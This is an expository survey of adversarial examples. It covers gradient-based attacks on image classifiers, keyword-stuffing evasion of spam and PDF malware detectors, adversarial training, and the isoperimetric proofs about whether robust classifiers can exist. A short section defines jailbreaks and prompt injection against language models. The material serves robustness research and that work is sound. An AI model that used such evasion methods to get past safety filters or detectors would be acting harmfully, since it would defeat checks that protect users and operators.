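# Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable, and why attacks through text are hard to bound

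## What an adversarial example is and what "unavoidable" could mean

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning system mishandle it. The standard case is a photograph whose pixels have been changed so slightly that a person still sees the same golden retriever, but an image-recognition program now labels it "cabbage butterfly". Higham (2023) produced this example in *Can We Rely on AI?* by lightly editing a demonstration script for a commercial mathematics package. Spammers do something similar when they reword a message to get past a filter, as do people who write prompts that get forbidden answers from a chatbot.

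Researchers have studied adversarial examples since 2004 and have found no general defense. Since 2018, several groups have proved that every classifier must have them for certain kinds of high-dimensional data. How much these proofs settle depends on what counts as an adversarial example and what "must have" means.

### Images as points, classifiers as regions

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier can sort the images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, by the digit they show. Each image is a grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 784 values fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Every possible picture of this size is therefore a point in a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and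 most of these pictures look like static.

A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each class, which is how *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines it. Every point falls in some region, so the static gets a label too. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes from one class to another, and an attack on an image moves its point across that surface.

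How far the point has to move depends on how one measures distance. Researchers mostly use three measures:

- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares, take the square root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, however many other pixels change.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change at all, by whatever amount.

If an attacker shifts every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1, the ℓ2 distance is 2.8 and the ℓ0 distance is 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by all three measures. The largest possible ℓ2 distance between two images is 28.

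The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the attacker may move the input. It is a proxy for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for setting it very low. Digital images often store brightness in 256 steps and discard anything finer, so a classifier should not respond to a change smaller than one step. Yet they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, with a budget of about one step per pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255 per pixel as a typical budget. They call resistance within such a budget necessary but not sufficient for security, since a real attacker need not keep the change small.

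### The discovery

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial examples to work on spam, ten years before the 2013 and 2014 work on deep neural networks where many accounts start. In 2004 and 2005, two groups showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, and leave the message readable.

Two papers from 2013 made the subject prominent. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (cited here as 2017, the date of the later online version), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords but cannot easily remove them without breaking the file, and 5 to 10 additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector.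 Attacks planned with inside knowledge of the target worked only slightly better than attacks planned on a substitute detector, which the researchers trained on only 100 files labeled with the target's answers.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition and introduced the name "adversarial examples". For every network they studied and every image they tried, they produced a near-identical image that the network misclassified. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while deliberate distortions about a sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero. Some of the distortions also worked on other networks. Those computed against one digit classifier made a smaller classifier err on 20.3% of images, while larger random noise caused it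 no errors.

### Following the gradient, and training against it

Engineers train a network using a loss function, which gives a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows which way to adjust each of the network's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker runs nearly the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. The gradient then shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss.

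The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss L: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Small shifts suffice because they add up. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, the shift changes the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. An attacker can also take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the total change to the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that this produces better results than the single step, which Goodfellow and colleagues designed for speed.

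All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can see the network's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only inputs and outputs. They can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and watching the output, or attack a substitute model and hope the same adversarial example works on the target.

The obvious defense is adversarial training, which means making adversarial examples against the current network, training it on them with their correct labels, and repeating as the network changes. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut a digit classifier's error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) stated the aim as a game with two nested steps. For each training image x with label y, the attacker picks the change δ within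 the budget that maximizes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). The trainer picks the weights θ that minimize the average of those maximum losses.

Their best networks, trained against many-step attacks, reached a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the best known attack. A better attack could lower this share, so it is an upper limit on the true figure. These results are from 2017, but Rando and colleagues describe even this small-perturbation version, which they call a "toy" problem, as still largely unsolved.

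### Three definitions that can disagree

An attack succeeds if the classifier gets the altered input wrong, but what counts as wrong depends on the standard of comparison. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three such standards in the literature. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered input, h the classifier's answer and c the true answer.

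- Changed prediction: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer differs from its own earlier answer.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the truth about the original input.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the truth about the altered input.

Suppose a message is junk exactly when it contains both "free" and "prize", but a filter has learned a slightly wrong rule that also requires "click". The attacker may add or delete one word.

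| Original contains | Change | True class, before and after | Filter's answer, before and after | Adversarial example under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize, click | delete "free" | junk, legitimate | junk, legitimate | changed prediction; corrupted instance |
| prize | add "free" | legitimate, junk | legitimate, legitimate | error region |
| free, prize | add "click" | junk, junk | legitimate, junk | changed prediction |

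In the last row, the "attack" repairs a mistake. The definitions can also give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the average number of changes an attacker needs for rules of this kind on random inputs. If the learned rule has 40 conditions and the true rule has 4, the changed-prediction definition makes the filter look four times as robust as it is. The attacker needs about 20 changes on average to alter the prediction, but at most 5 to reach an input that the filter gets wrong.

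For images, the three definitions are usually nearly equivalent, because an accurate classifier is nearly always right about the original and a tiny change almost never alters what the picture shows (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*). Experimenters can seldom choose freely among them anyway. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the error-region definition is typically not measurable, because nobody has labelled the altered images.

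The choice of definition matters for proofs. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples in the error-region sense, because it makes no errors. In the other two senses it can have many, wherever the true class changes within the budget. So if a theorem implies that even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples, it shows that the true classes lie close together, which is not a fault in the classifier.

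### The looser definition for language models

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the text it receives before answering is the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model produce what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats jailbreaking as the form that adversarial examples take in language models. In prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page or document, and the model follows it as if its user had written it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, lists "direct prompting" and "indirect prompt injection" separately under generative AI and reserves "evasion" for classifiers and other predictive systems.

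In this setting, there is no budget limiting how much an attacker can change the input. Researchers needed that limit for image classifiers because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack. A language model should never give out forbidden material, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input to stay close to, and any string that produces such material counts as an adversarial example. Rando and colleagues observe that, taken literally, this definition also covers a request to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed in, which exposes no new weakness.

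### What "always exist" can claim

The weakest version of the claim that adversarial examples always exist is that some inputs have them. This is nearly trivial, because any image classifier that gives more than one answer has a decision boundary, and a small change can move points right beside the boundary across it. A user could accept this if nearly all real inputs were far from the boundary. The more serious claim is that most inputs have adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues gave experimental evidence for this by finding adversarial examples for every image they tried. Shafahi and colleagues proved that almost every input of a class is either already misclassified or a short distance from the boundary, provided that the class is not packed too tightly into a small part of the space.

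Adversarial examples could also be unavoidable for every possible classifier or only for those that training produces. A claim about every possible classifier needs a proof, because no experiment can cover classifiers that nobody has built, and a proof needs assumptions about the data. Higham concludes that a designer can escape such a theorem by making one of its assumptions fail. A claim about trained classifiers rests on experiments and can be true even if the universal claim is false. Goodfellow and colleagues noted early on that a large enough network can represent a function that resists small perturbations, but nothing guarantees that training will find it. Researchers have not yet reconciled the proofs with the experiments. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the same images at a range of resolutions, attacks grew easier as the number of pixels rose, although the data departed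 from what most of the proofs assume. They leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and data or in the design of the networks.

Finally, an adversarial example can exist even if an attacker cannot feasibly find it. In the same way, some string opens every password-protected account, but the account is protected because that string is hard to find. Diochnos and colleagues say that they define risk and robustness only by whether a nearby bad input exists, and that finding it may be computationally infeasible. Mądry and colleagues also distinguish a network without adversarial examples from one whose adversarial examples an attacker cannot easily find. They restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found no unusually bad case, but they could not rule out an isolated one.

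A failed search is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. In the 2013 experiments on PDF files, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors because their output was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction. Once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, many more attacks succeeded. Only a certificate, a proof that the answer stays the same for every input in a stated set, can show that the set contains no adversarial example.

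If an adversarial example can be any string, hardly anyone doubts that some prompt will make a language model produce forbidden output. The main open question is how much skill, time and money it takes to find such a prompt. Another is whether the output is useful to the person who wanted it.

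## The geometric proof that most points lie near a boundary

The proofs that every classifier has adversarial examples rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. One of these coordinates is the point's height above or below the equator. On an ordinary globe, where n is 3, the band up to a height of 0.1 on either side of the equator (about 6 degrees) covers a tenth of the surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). On a sphere in that many dimensions, the typical height is 0.018, and the same band contains all but about three in every hundred million points.

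The choice of poles is arbitrary, so most points lie near any cut through the middle of the sphere. A classifier also divides the space, usually along a much less regular boundary. Shafahi and colleagues used a classical result in geometry to show that this irregularity cannot keep most points away from the boundary.

### The theorem for a sphere

The proof assumes that all inputs lie on the sphere, that the classifier gives every point exactly one label, and that distance is measured along the surface. It applies to any class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. Only one class can cover more than half, so this condition excludes at most one class.

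1. The points with any other label fill at least half the sphere.
2. Widen that set by ε, which means adding every point within a distance ε of it. By an isoperimetric inequality that goes back to the mathematician Paul Lévy, the result is at least as large as a half-sphere widened by ε.
3. A half-sphere widened by ε covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. A member of the chosen class is safe if it has the right label and no point within ε has a different one. The safe points are therefore those outside the widened set, and they fill at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
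5. The class may be denser in some places than in others. Let V be its peak density, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. At worst the whole safe region has this density, so a random member of the class is safe with a probability of at most V times the region's size.

For a random member of the class, then, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that an adversarial example lies within ε is at least

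1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The proof depends mostly on its second step, which uses an isoperimetric inequality. The classical version states that the sphere has the smallest area of all closed surfaces around a given volume. Lévy's version applies to sets on the sphere itself, and states that a half-sphere grows least, of all sets covering half the sphere, when widened by a given distance. A set with a ragged edge, or one made of many scattered pieces, has more border and grows faster. The half-sphere's growth is therefore a lower bound for sets of any shape, which is why the shape of the classifier's regions does not appear in the formula.

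For ε = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Dimensions n | Unsafe share of the class if V = 1 | V at which the guarantee disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 38% | 1.6 |
| 100 | at least 62% | 2.6 |
| 784 (as in MNIST) | at least 98.8% | 80 |
| 3,072 (as in CIFAR-10) | all but 1.3 in ten million | 7.4 million |

The bound is loose in low dimensions. On a globe, a half-sphere widened by 0.1 covers 55% of the surface, but the bound guarantees only 38%. V = 1 is an extreme case, because a class spread evenly over the whole sphere overlaps every other class, and no classifier could sort such data well. A fairer case is ten classes that divide the sphere evenly without overlapping. V is then 10 and a perfect classifier exists, but in 3,072 dimensions all but about 1.3 in a million points are still within 0.1 of another class.

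In 3,072 dimensions, a class can have a peak density of 7.4 million and still cover what looks like almost half the sphere. A cap around the pole that stops about 5 degrees short of the equator holds only about one part in 7.4 million of the surface, so a class spread evenly over it is already concentrated enough to make the guarantee vacuous. If the cap stops 10 degrees short, V exceeds 10²¹. The theorem is therefore very strong for classes that spread through the whole space and guarantees nothing for classes confined to a slightly smaller part of it. Those classes may still be vulnerable, but this proof cannot establish whether they are.

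The argument assumes nothing about learning. It applies to any classifier that gives each point one label, including a neural network, a lookup table, a list of hand-written rules or a person sorting pictures. While its assumptions about the classes hold, no training method, network design or amount of data can avoid its conclusion. Because it applies to every such classifier, it cannot explain why one is easier to fool than another.

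### The theorem for images

Images with brightness values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than the surface of a sphere, so the proof needs a different second step. In a cube, no single shape always grows least when widened, because the best shape depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues instead start with points whose coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the bell curve. For such Gaussian data, the set that grows least when widened is known to be a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. They then convert each coordinate into a brightness value with a formula that turns the bell curve into an even spread from 0 to 1. The conversion shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π), so points that were close stay close and the inequality carries over to the cube.

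For straight-line distance ℓ2, the unsafe share of a class is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. The original statement of the theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the proof leads to π, and the formula above includes their correction.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is unsafe. An ε of 1 lets an attacker turn one black pixel white, or shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.018, between four and five of the usual 256 brightness steps. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, n, but the cube's diagonal has length √n, so a fixed ε is a smaller fraction of the diagonal as n grows.

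This guarantee disappears when U reaches 145. With ε = 10, which Shafahi and colleagues use to illustrate attacks on larger photographs, U would have to reach about 10¹³⁸. In 3,072 dimensions, a class can exceed even that without being confined to a much smaller range of pixel values. If it is spread evenly over a smaller cube, sides of 0.9 are enough to exceed 10¹³⁸, and sides of 0.998 are enough to exceed 145.

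The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any one pixel. The formula is the same, but the whole cube is only 1 across in this measure, so realistic budgets are small fractions. At the typical budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number, which doesn't rule anything out.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets really do grow about that slowly, so the result is not a defect of their method. Consider a classifier that looks at a single pixel and answers "dark" or "light" according to whether its value is below or above 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the answer only if that pixel is already within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of 6% of the cube however many other pixels there are. A theorem about every classifier has to cover this one, so it cannot guarantee that a larger fraction of points is vulnerable to that budget. If a classifier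 instead uses the average of all 3,072 values, small shifts in the same direction add up, and the same budget can change its answer for all but a few points in a billion.

Having many classes helps the attacker somewhat. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so at least one class occupies no more than a thousandth of the cube. If the images of that class are spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, a sharper form of the bound implies that at least 23% of them are unsafe at 8/255.

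### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

A second line of proof assumes only that the classifier makes some mistakes, not that the classes spread through the space and border on one another. It shows that even when mistakes are rare, almost every point lies close to a misclassified one.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with a known solution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. A perfect rule is to compare the point's distance from the centre with 1.15. To fool this rule, an attacker would have to move a point by 0.15. The sphere theorem does not apply, because every point on the inner sphere has the same correct label.

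They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. Then they ran a gradient attack that kept each altered point on its own sphere, so its true class could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical point therefore had an error nearby, even though errors were too rare for ordinary testing to find.

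Isoperimetry explains this as well. Of all the sets of errors of a given size, the one that stays farthest from a typical point is a cap around a pole. In high dimensions, even a tiny cap reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. If μ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1% it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. In 3,072 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows only 0.042.

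Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever they could measure a network's error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. For this task, then, the only way to make the networks much more robust was to make them more accurate.

One of the designs, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, could achieve perfect accuracy. With unlimited data, it learned an ellipsoid that fitted between the two spheres and left no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the ellipsoid lay outside the gap along more than 300 of its 500 axes, although its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion.

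The link between error rate and distance was weaker for real images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate alone does not explain why they were so close.

### The same argument in other spaces

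*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalizes the argument beyond the sphere. It describes a space by its concentration function α(b), the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set that fills at least half the space. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. The proof widens the set of errors twice.

Suppose that the errors fill more than a fraction α(b₁) of the space. Widening them by b₁ must then cover more than half of the space. Otherwise, the points farther than b₁ from every error would fill at least half, and widening those points by b₁ would miss at most α(b₁) of the space. The errors fill more than that, so some error would lie within b₁ of one of those points, which is a contradiction. Since the widened set of errors fills more than half of the space, widening it again by b₂ covers all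 but at most α(b₂).

On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, with errors on 1% of points, the first widening, to half the sphere, takes a budget of about 0.052, and the second, to 99%, takes about the same. The exact isoperimetric inequality gives 0.042 for each step. The proof's constants are looser because it uses only a bound on α, so it also works in spaces where nobody knows which shape grows least. Mahloujifar and colleagues list several spaces with such bounds: the sphere, the cube, Gaussian data, the rotations of a high-dimensional space, the orderings of a list, and any input whose parts are statistically independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the rotations to study image networks with random weights.

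Diochnos and colleagues calculated bounds for strings of n random bits. If a classifier gets 1% of the strings wrong, flipping at most about 1.17√n bits in each is enough to make it wrong on half of all strings, and about 2.34√n bits are enough for 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, these bounds are about 117 and 234 flips.

These results use the error-region definition, so they do not apply to a perfect classifier, but being nearly perfect helps little. In spaces like the sphere, the distance to the nearest error still shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added if the error rate falls more slowly than exponentially.

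### Images from a generative model

Photographs are not spread evenly over a cube or a sphere. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) instead assumed that images come from a generative model, a program that turns a list of d random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. They assumed that the numbers are Gaussian and that the program is smooth. In the simplest case, smooth means that moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the image by at most L times t.

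The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then applies to the latent vectors, and smoothness carries it over to the images. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images within a distance η of a different label is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. The size of that change relative to the image depends on d, which is the number of independent ways in which the images can vary, not the number of pixels. If the images are scaled to have a typical length of √d and L is 1, the change is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The generator can also produce the altered image, so the change need not look like added static.

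Another theorem covers attacks that work on more than one classifier. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, and no class comes too close to containing half of the images, the same change fools both classifiers on at least the share above minus 2δ. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so they must have many adversarial examples in common.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with real networks, using a generator with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by changes of at most 10% of an image's length. An adversarially trained network failed that often with changes of 0.2%, and ordinary networks with changes of about 0.02%. For photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36%, and the figure for the best network was 1.4%. The geometry would allow classifiers tens of times more robust than these. Part of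 the gap may come from the bound itself, because Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the generator's smoothness is too cautious.

Their theorem also applies to human vision, because a person who names pictures is a classifier. If tiny changes do not alter what people see, then no generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images. Similarly, when the cube theorem implies that changes of a given small size can fool every classifier, it implies that they can fool people too. If people are not fooled, one of the assumptions about the images must be false.

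### Ways around the theorems

Shafahi and colleagues describe several ways around their results. The first is a class so concentrated that its peak density grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Images may even lie on a curved sheet inside the cube that has no volume, which makes the density infinite. They reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the sheet some thickness, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. The density is then finite, but it may still be far too high for the bound to be meaningful. Whether it is too high for real photographs has to be measured.

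The second escape is to let the classifier answer "don't know". It could then label only small regions around genuine images and reject everything between them. Shafahi and colleagues object that an attacker could still do damage by pushing good images into the rejected region. A stronger objection comes from Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose that a classifier with this option labels a genuine image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr turns it into an ordinary classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2:

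- If the original classifier accepts an input, keep its label.
- If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

An attacker who has moved an image by at most ε/2 cannot defeat this procedure. The search will find an accepted input, because the genuine image is within range. That input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the genuine image, where every accepted input has the right label. The search may take impossibly long, but the theorems apply to every classifier, regardless of computing time. A "don't know" option can therefore at most double the distance at which failure becomes unavoidable. If every ordinary classifier must fail at a budget of 0.1, every classifier with the option must fail at 0.2. Tramèr also applied the construction to 14 published detectors of adversarial examples. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied an ordinary classifier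 far more robust than any researchers had built.

A third possibility is that adversarial examples exist but take too long to compute. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) rules this out for inputs whose parts are statistically independent, by giving attacks that run in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size). *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends such attacks to classifiers whose error rate is small but not negligible. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so neither result rules out that the difficulty of computing attacks could protect an image classifier.

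Shafahi and colleagues also suggest compressing images to fewer dimensions before classifying them. This could help if the compression does not reduce accuracy or pack the classes much more densely.

The theorems also allow robust classifiers when the budget is small enough. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, study Gaussian data and classifiers for which the share of points within a distance r of the boundary is at most Kr. For a flat boundary or a ball, K stays below a constant regardless of dimension, but for other convex shapes it can grow with the fourth root of the dimension. Their algorithm learns a classifier that makes almost as few errors as the best one with the given K, while keeping the share of points near the boundary to a constant times Kr. For small r, its running time is roughly the dimension raised to the power K²/e², where e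 is the extra error allowed. With K = 1 and e = 0.1, that is about the hundredth power, so the result proves that such learning is possible but does not provide a practical method.

This is consistent with the sphere theorem because the budgets differ relative to the typical spread of a single coordinate. In Gaussian data that spread is 1, and only 8% of points lie within 0.1 of a flat boundary through the middle, in any number of dimensions. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions the spread is 0.018, so a budget of 0.1 is more than five times the spread and can reach the boundary from almost anywhere.

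## Whether real images meet the assumptions of the proof

The theorems for the sphere and the cube guarantee adversarial examples only for classes that spread through the input space. Photographs may not meet this condition, because their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, whereas a random point in the cube looks like static. Several groups have tried to measure how tightly real images are packed and whether tight packing makes classifiers safer.

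### More pixels without more content

Photographs with many pixels seem harder to defend than small images of digits, and the sphere theorem gets stronger as dimensions are added. To change the number of pixels without changing the content, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, an image has 56 by 56 pixels, or 3,136 dimensions instead of 784. The enlargement multiplies the ℓ2 distance between any two digits by b.

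They proved that the enlargement leaves the limit on robustness unchanged. If every classifier for the original digits can be fooled on a share p of a class with a budget of ε, every classifier for the enlarged digits can be fooled on the same share with a budget of bε, and the reverse also holds. This is because either kind of classifier can do the other's job:

- To classify a small digit with a classifier for large ones, enlarge it first. A change of size ε becomes a change of size bε.
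- To classify a large digit with a classifier for small ones, average each block first. A change of size bε shrinks to ε or less.

In the cube theorem, the peak density U of a class grows exactly fast enough to cancel the effect of the added dimensions.

Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digits were enlarged. The limit had not fallen, so the cause was the training. After adversarial training, the budget needed to fool the networks doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the limit.

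Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 by 56 digits with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes too and nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to image content. Neighbouring pixels are less alike in the photographs than in the digits, so the classes spread in more directions and their peak density is lower. But they did not measure that density, and networks are also less accurate on CIFAR-10, so the comparison is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it.

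### How far errors have to reach

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured concentration on the images themselves. They looked for a set of errors that covers a given share of the images and, when widened by ε, takes in as few others as possible. The widened set's share of the images is the lowest failure rate under attack that concentration allows.

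Nobody can search every possible error set, so the researchers searched only sets built from simple shapes. For ℓ∞, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and counted everything outside the boxes as error. For ℓ2, they built the error set out of balls. They proved that their estimate converges to the true minimum as the numbers of shapes and images grow together. They used only a few dozen shapes, so a better set may still exist, and the estimates probably overstate how much vulnerability to adversarial examples is unavoidable.

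On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an error set covering 5.94% of the test images grew to 18.13%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.49, another grew from 5.14% to 5.83%. If photographs filled the cube evenly, any error set of that size would grow to at least 34% under the same ℓ2 budget, by the isoperimetric inequality for the cube. CIFAR-10 is therefore much less concentrated than the cube.

The researchers also compared their error sets with published networks that had similar error rates. The networks in the first and last rows are from Mądry and colleagues.

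| Images and budget | Trained network's errors, before and after attack | Error set, before and after widening |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 1.20%, 10.70% | 1.35%, 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 of 1.5 | 1.00%, 20.00% | 1.08%, 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 12.70%, 52.96% | 14.22%, 29.21% |

Only the first network comes close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration accounts for failures on at most about 29% of images, but the network fails on 53%. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only cause, and that either more robust classifiers are possible or something else stops training from finding them. The middle row is also some evidence against the idea that hardened digit networks are near their limit, because Shafahi and colleagues measured those networks by ℓ2 distance.

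The better classifier in this comparison is hypothetical. It gives the true answer everywhere outside the error set, and nobody knows how to train it.

### Small volumes and separate classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that classes must occupy very little volume for a robust classifier to exist. They call this "concentration", but it is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead.

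If images are scaled to lie in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier withstands every change of size up to ε on all but a fraction δ of them, then at least one class has a fraction 1 − δ of its images in a set that fills at most exp(−nε) of the region the classifier gives that label, where n is the number of dimensions. These images lie more than ε from the region's boundary, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional shape removes almost all of its volume. For ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the set fills at most about 10⁻¹³³ of the region. The condition is easier to meet than this number suggests, because shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 reduces its volume by enough.

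Localization is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that contains all but a share δ of it, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then assign to each class all points within ε of its set, with little overlap, and an attacker who can move an image by at most ε defeats it on at most a share δ + γ of the images.

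Their example on the sphere shows how the earlier guarantee can fail. One class lies in the cap within 0.1 of a pole, and its density grows without limit towards the pole. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class has infinite peak density, so the sphere theorem guarantees nothing for it. A flat cut along the edge of the cap is a robust classifier, because an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can cross it only from the outermost tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, from almost none of the second.

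Pal and colleagues think photographs of different classes are separated too, because a small change to a picture of a dog does not make people see a cat. They add that the sets of dog and cat pictures may be so complicated that finding a robust boundary between them is computationally hard.

### The same photographs at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in three datasets and then attacked networks trained on them. One has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and another has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. The third has 17,411 synthetic images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one. The researchers shrank large originals to several sizes, so the bigger versions contain real detail and not just copied pixels.

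To estimate the volume of a class, they drew a box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), so its average side (the geometric mean) is e^(−λ), compared with 1 for the cube. A larger λ means stronger localization. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the average side fell from 0.45 to 0.05. Over the same range of image sizes, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for the dishes and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generators.

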